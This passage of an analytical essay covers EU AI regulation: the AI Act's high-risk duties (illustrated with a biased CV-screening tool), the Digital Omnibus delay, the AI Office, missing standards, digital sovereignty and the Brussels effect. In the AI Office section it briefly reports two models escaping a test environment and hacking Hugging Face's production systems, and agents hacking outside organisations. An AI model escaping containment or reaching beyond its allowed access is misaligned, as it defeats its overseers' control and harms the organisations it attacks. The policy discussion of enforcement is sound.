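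The guidelines most influenced which subjects the high-risk obligations covered, especially human oversight, transparency and data quality. They had much less influence on the decision to legislate, the risk tiers or the conformity assessment. This supports Stix's view that the EU's documents built on one another, but the guidelines were one source among several.

### A CV-screening tool under the guidelines and the proposal

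Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company trained it on ten years of hiring decisions by employers who mostly chose men for engineering jobs, and the tool learned to rank women lower.

A company that follows the guidelines would use the assessment list to look for this kind of bias. It would consult people the tool affects, such as applicants and workers' representatives, and check that disabled people can use the application system. It would make sure rejected applicants could learn why and challenge the result. If removing the bias made the tool less accurate by the company's own measure, the company would weigh fairness against accuracy and write down its reasons. But the company could skip all of this, or go through the list and change nothing, and still sell the tool.

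Under the 2021 proposal, the tool is a high-risk system, so the company must examine the training data for possible biases before selling the tool. It may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. It must also test the tool against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. The employer must receive instructions that state the tool's accuracy and how well it performs for the groups of people it will be used on. The recruiter must be able to override a ranking, and the company must design the tool so that the recruiter can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

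The company then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in a public EU database. A national authority can later demand the documents and logs. If the company has neglected the bias, the authority can order it to fix or withdraw the tool and impose a fine.

The most important change is that the company no longer makes the final judgment on whether it has done enough. But its duties have also become narrower. The company must inform the employer and public authorities, but the proposal gives the rejected applicant no right to an explanation and no way to complain. Consulting workers has become optional. The proposal also sets no limit on how far the rankings of men and women may differ, so the company chooses the first threshold itself.

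### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Under Article 9, a provider must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until those that remain are "judged acceptable". The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in an article on the AI Act that the EU wrongly treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Experts may find a risk acceptable while the people exposed to it have good reasons not to trust the system or the institution that uses it.

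Smuha, who had defended the AI HLEG in 2019, later criticized the proposal. Smuha et al. (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, note that the group had left "lawful AI" aside, so the Commission had to work out what the law should require. They wanted the Commission to build on fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and thought it had protected all three too weakly. They object to treating rights as one more risk for a company to manage. If a tool rejects a woman because of her sex, it wrongs her even if such errors are rare and the company's average results are good. A government that interferes with a right normally has to show that this is necessary and proportionate, whereas the proposal would let most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own systems. ALLAI wanted outside bodies to assess all high-risk systems and affected people to have a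 right to request an explanation.

The best reply is that the proposal was meant to work alongside data protection and equality laws, which continue to apply and which the new obligations make easier to enforce. An applicant who suspects discrimination usually cannot see how the software ranked her, and many applicants never suspect anything. Checks before the software is sold can catch bias that no individual would discover, and logs can later serve as evidence. Regulators of medicines and aircraft also accept some risk, because otherwise they could not approve anything.

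This justifies regulating AI partly as a product, but not leaving the people affected without rights, because logs help an applicant only if she or someone acting for her can access them. Parliament and the Council accepted part of the criticism and added three things to the final AI Act: a right to complain to the authorities, a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and a duty for some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

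Legislators also mentioned the Ethics Guidelines by name. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists all seven requirements, including societal and environmental well-being, but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". A recital explains the purpose of a law and creates no duties. Elsewhere, the Act suggests the guidelines as one source for voluntary codes of conduct, so a company can still commit to the parts that the Commission left out in 2021.

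## Whether the EU offered a third way on AI

In her abstract, Stix starts from the common view that AI is a competition between the United States and China, and presents the EU as a third way to govern the technology. Her claim is about governance, so the EU could succeed without building the best models. But a government that depends on foreign companies for its technology has less freedom to regulate them, so her third way needs both effective rules and enough European infrastructure to support them.

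Some critics think the rules hold Europe back. An essay in IP Quarterly argues that European firms are failing under excessive compliance requirements, while global technology companies expand their legal departments and keep growing. On this view, Europe became more dependent on innovation from elsewhere as it regulated more successfully. The essay's model is the aircraft maker Airbus, which France and Germany founded in 1970 by pooling their resources to compete with Boeing.

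Others fear that Europe is abandoning what made its approach distinct. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) warned that by turning to deregulation, the EU could weaken democratic oversight and its own credibility in setting norms. She also wanted more investment and European digital infrastructure, so the two camps disagree much more about regulation than about industrial policy.

### How general-purpose models entered the law

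The 2021 proposal took three years to become law. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and their negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May.

The most important addition to the 2021 draft was a chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable. The draft had no separate rules for these models, and legislators were still amending it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as the French company Mistral.

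They did not succeed. Under the final Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties are lighter for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

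In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) see the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI as a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance, though they question whether the rules are enforceable and will last. The chapter gave the EU something distinctive, but it is poor evidence that the EU had a long-term plan, because legislators wrote it in response to an American product and over the objections of the EU's three largest economies.

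### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The duties for high-risk systems still do not apply. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act. Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the governments' approval to 29 June. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

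| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the annex, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

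The legislators said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. As a result, they wrote, the burden on companies was heavier than expected. This partly supports the critics who complain of excessive compliance costs, because firms had to prepare for duties that nobody had yet spelled out. But duties that have never applied can't explain why Europe fell behind, which the Commission was already worried about in 2018.

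The Omnibus also changed some of the rules themselves. Companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. AI in machinery moves to the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law by August 2028. The Commission can also limit certain duties where another product law gives the same protection. The legislators also added a ninth ban, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists it alongside the original eight.

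The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, was disappointed by the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls them "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels merely bought more time. She is largely right about the text, since the core duties for uses such as hiring remain. The fact that they remain also counts against the view that the EU has already given up its distinctive protections.

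The delay still harms the people the law should protect. A company that puts a CV-screening tool on the market before the duties begin can keep selling it afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but companies now have sixteen more months to qualify for it. A private employer could therefore still be ranking applicants in 2030 with a tool that nobody has had to check for bias.

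Redress has been weakened more. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a liability law to make it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, and a rejected job applicant has usually suffered none of these. Critics such as Csernatoni have the stronger case on redress.

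### An office inside the Commission

In January 2024, the Commission set up the AI Office within DG Connect instead of creating a separate agency. Other bodies share the tasks that Stix had considered for an agency. The AI Board coordinates the member states, and the Scientific Panel's 60 experts advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, and national authorities supervise the bodies that assess systems.

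This arrangement provides much of the expertise that Stix wanted but less of the independence. The panel's members are independent, but the Commission decides what to do with their advice. The Commission also proposes changes to the law, amends the high-risk list and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so it still judges much of its own work.

The AI Office has strong powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. The Omnibus gave the office more work, including supervising many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus also directs the Commission to allocate adequate staff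 and money, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A serious incident had already occurred in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

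Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Act grew out of product regulation, so its duties mostly begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. A company could therefore argue that an unreleased model that escaped during a test was not yet subject to the rules. The argument is weaker for a model already on sale, because its provider must manage its systemic risks and report serious incidents.

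The Commission has so far imposed no fines. By late November it had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties now depend on those declarations. Stix had raised the same concern about an AI agency in 2021.

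### The missing standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on how providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development, according to the European Parliament.

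Without these standards and the presumption of compliance they bring, the provider of a CV-screening tool has to choose its own tests and thresholds, which a national authority may later reject. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to reduce that uncertainty much more easily than a start-up can, so late standards make the law both weaker and more burdensome.

For certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, a provider that fully applies harmonised standards may do its own conformity assessment, but otherwise it needs an outside body to do it. If the standards and the outside bodies are both late, the provider may have no practical way to comply.

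The delay is partly due to the ethical choices that the 2021 proposal left open and the Commission passed to standards bodies. Engineers can agree on how to measure the heat of a battery, but they have no special authority to decide how large a difference between the rankings of men and women is acceptable. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, find that the EU has intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree and taken part in working groups, especially on fundamental rights.

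Providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but it gives them no presumption of compliance.

### Chips, cloud services and models

The EU has invested more in computing since 2021. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that give researchers and companies access to supercomputers and technical help. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for a few much larger "gigafactories", megaprojects of a kind Stix had discussed in her chapter. Each would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly as many as the American company xAI had already installed at a single site in Memphis in 2024.

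Most of the chips in the European centres also come from Nvidia, an American company that has them made mainly in Taiwan. The EU has some leverage over chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. It has much less leverage in cloud services and models. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi estimated that about 70% of foundation models (large general-purpose models) developed since 2017 came from the United States. The largest European cloud provider had about 2% of the EU market.

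The AI Now Institute criticizes Draghi's account as a narrative that presents the dominance of American firms as proof of Europe's failure to compete. But dependence is a problem even for people who aren't concerned about competitiveness. *Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes an EU that can't control its own digital infrastructure or count on the United States as a trusted supplier.

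In June 2026 the Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes it as the first Commission framework to treat semiconductors, cloud and AI infrastructure, and software as connected parts of one strategy. This approach resembles the broad view of digital sovereignty that Stix took in 2021, but the package is too recent to have reduced Europe's dependence.

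Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* considers full AI sovereignty unrealistic for any country, including, by implication, the United States and China. IAPP's *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy* is more favourable to the EU, crediting it with combining binding rules, international partnerships and open-source models. Under such an approach, a hospital might keep patient data and diagnostic software on European servers while its office staff use an American chatbot. This partial independence is achievable and is enough for Stix's claim about governance, though it would not make Europe a leader in the technology.

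### The Brussels effect

A third way would matter more if other countries also adopted it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond its borders. The effect is *de facto* when companies change the products they sell elsewhere to match EU rules, and *de jure* when other governments adopt similar laws.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively predicted both for parts of the AI Act. A company is more likely to sell one version worldwide, they argued, if:

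- the EU market is too large to abandon;
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
- the EU has the expertise to write and enforce them well;
- customers will keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or less capable;
- separate versions are expensive to build and maintain.

They expected the effect to be especially likely for medical devices and some worker-management systems, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They estimated that the high-risk rules would cover 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

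Nobody can test the *de facto* prediction for high-risk systems until the duties on them apply. The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code of Practice in 2025, and a company that tests a model for Europe has little reason to train a different one for everyone else. But these companies had already published safety policies, so the code may have changed their behaviour only slightly. Meta refused to sign, and in 2024 it had withheld some of its models from the EU instead of selling one version everywhere, citing uncertainty about European regulation.

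There has been some *de jure* effect, but it has been patchy. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places special duties on "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's high-risk one. The law's maximum fine is only 30 million won, less than €20,000. Vietnam passed a law with risk tiers in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate had approved a risk-based bill a year earlier. In the United States, Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in May 2024 but later postponed it.

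Other governments either did not adopt similar rules or did not keep them. In 2023 the United Kingdom decided to rely on its existing regulators, and Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and contains no penalties. Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. That month, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government.

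China introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, before the AI Act was law, although Siegmann and Anderljung had thought it more likely than the United States to copy the EU. The EU was therefore not alone in regulating AI while others competed. Its rules differ from China's mainly in purpose, since China's also require providers to respect state controls on content, while the EU's limit some government uses of AI.

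The EU is now also trying to spread its approach through diplomacy, one of the routes that Siegmann and Anderljung described. It renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026, according to Uuk's account of a Financial Times report. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, but that it would take time.
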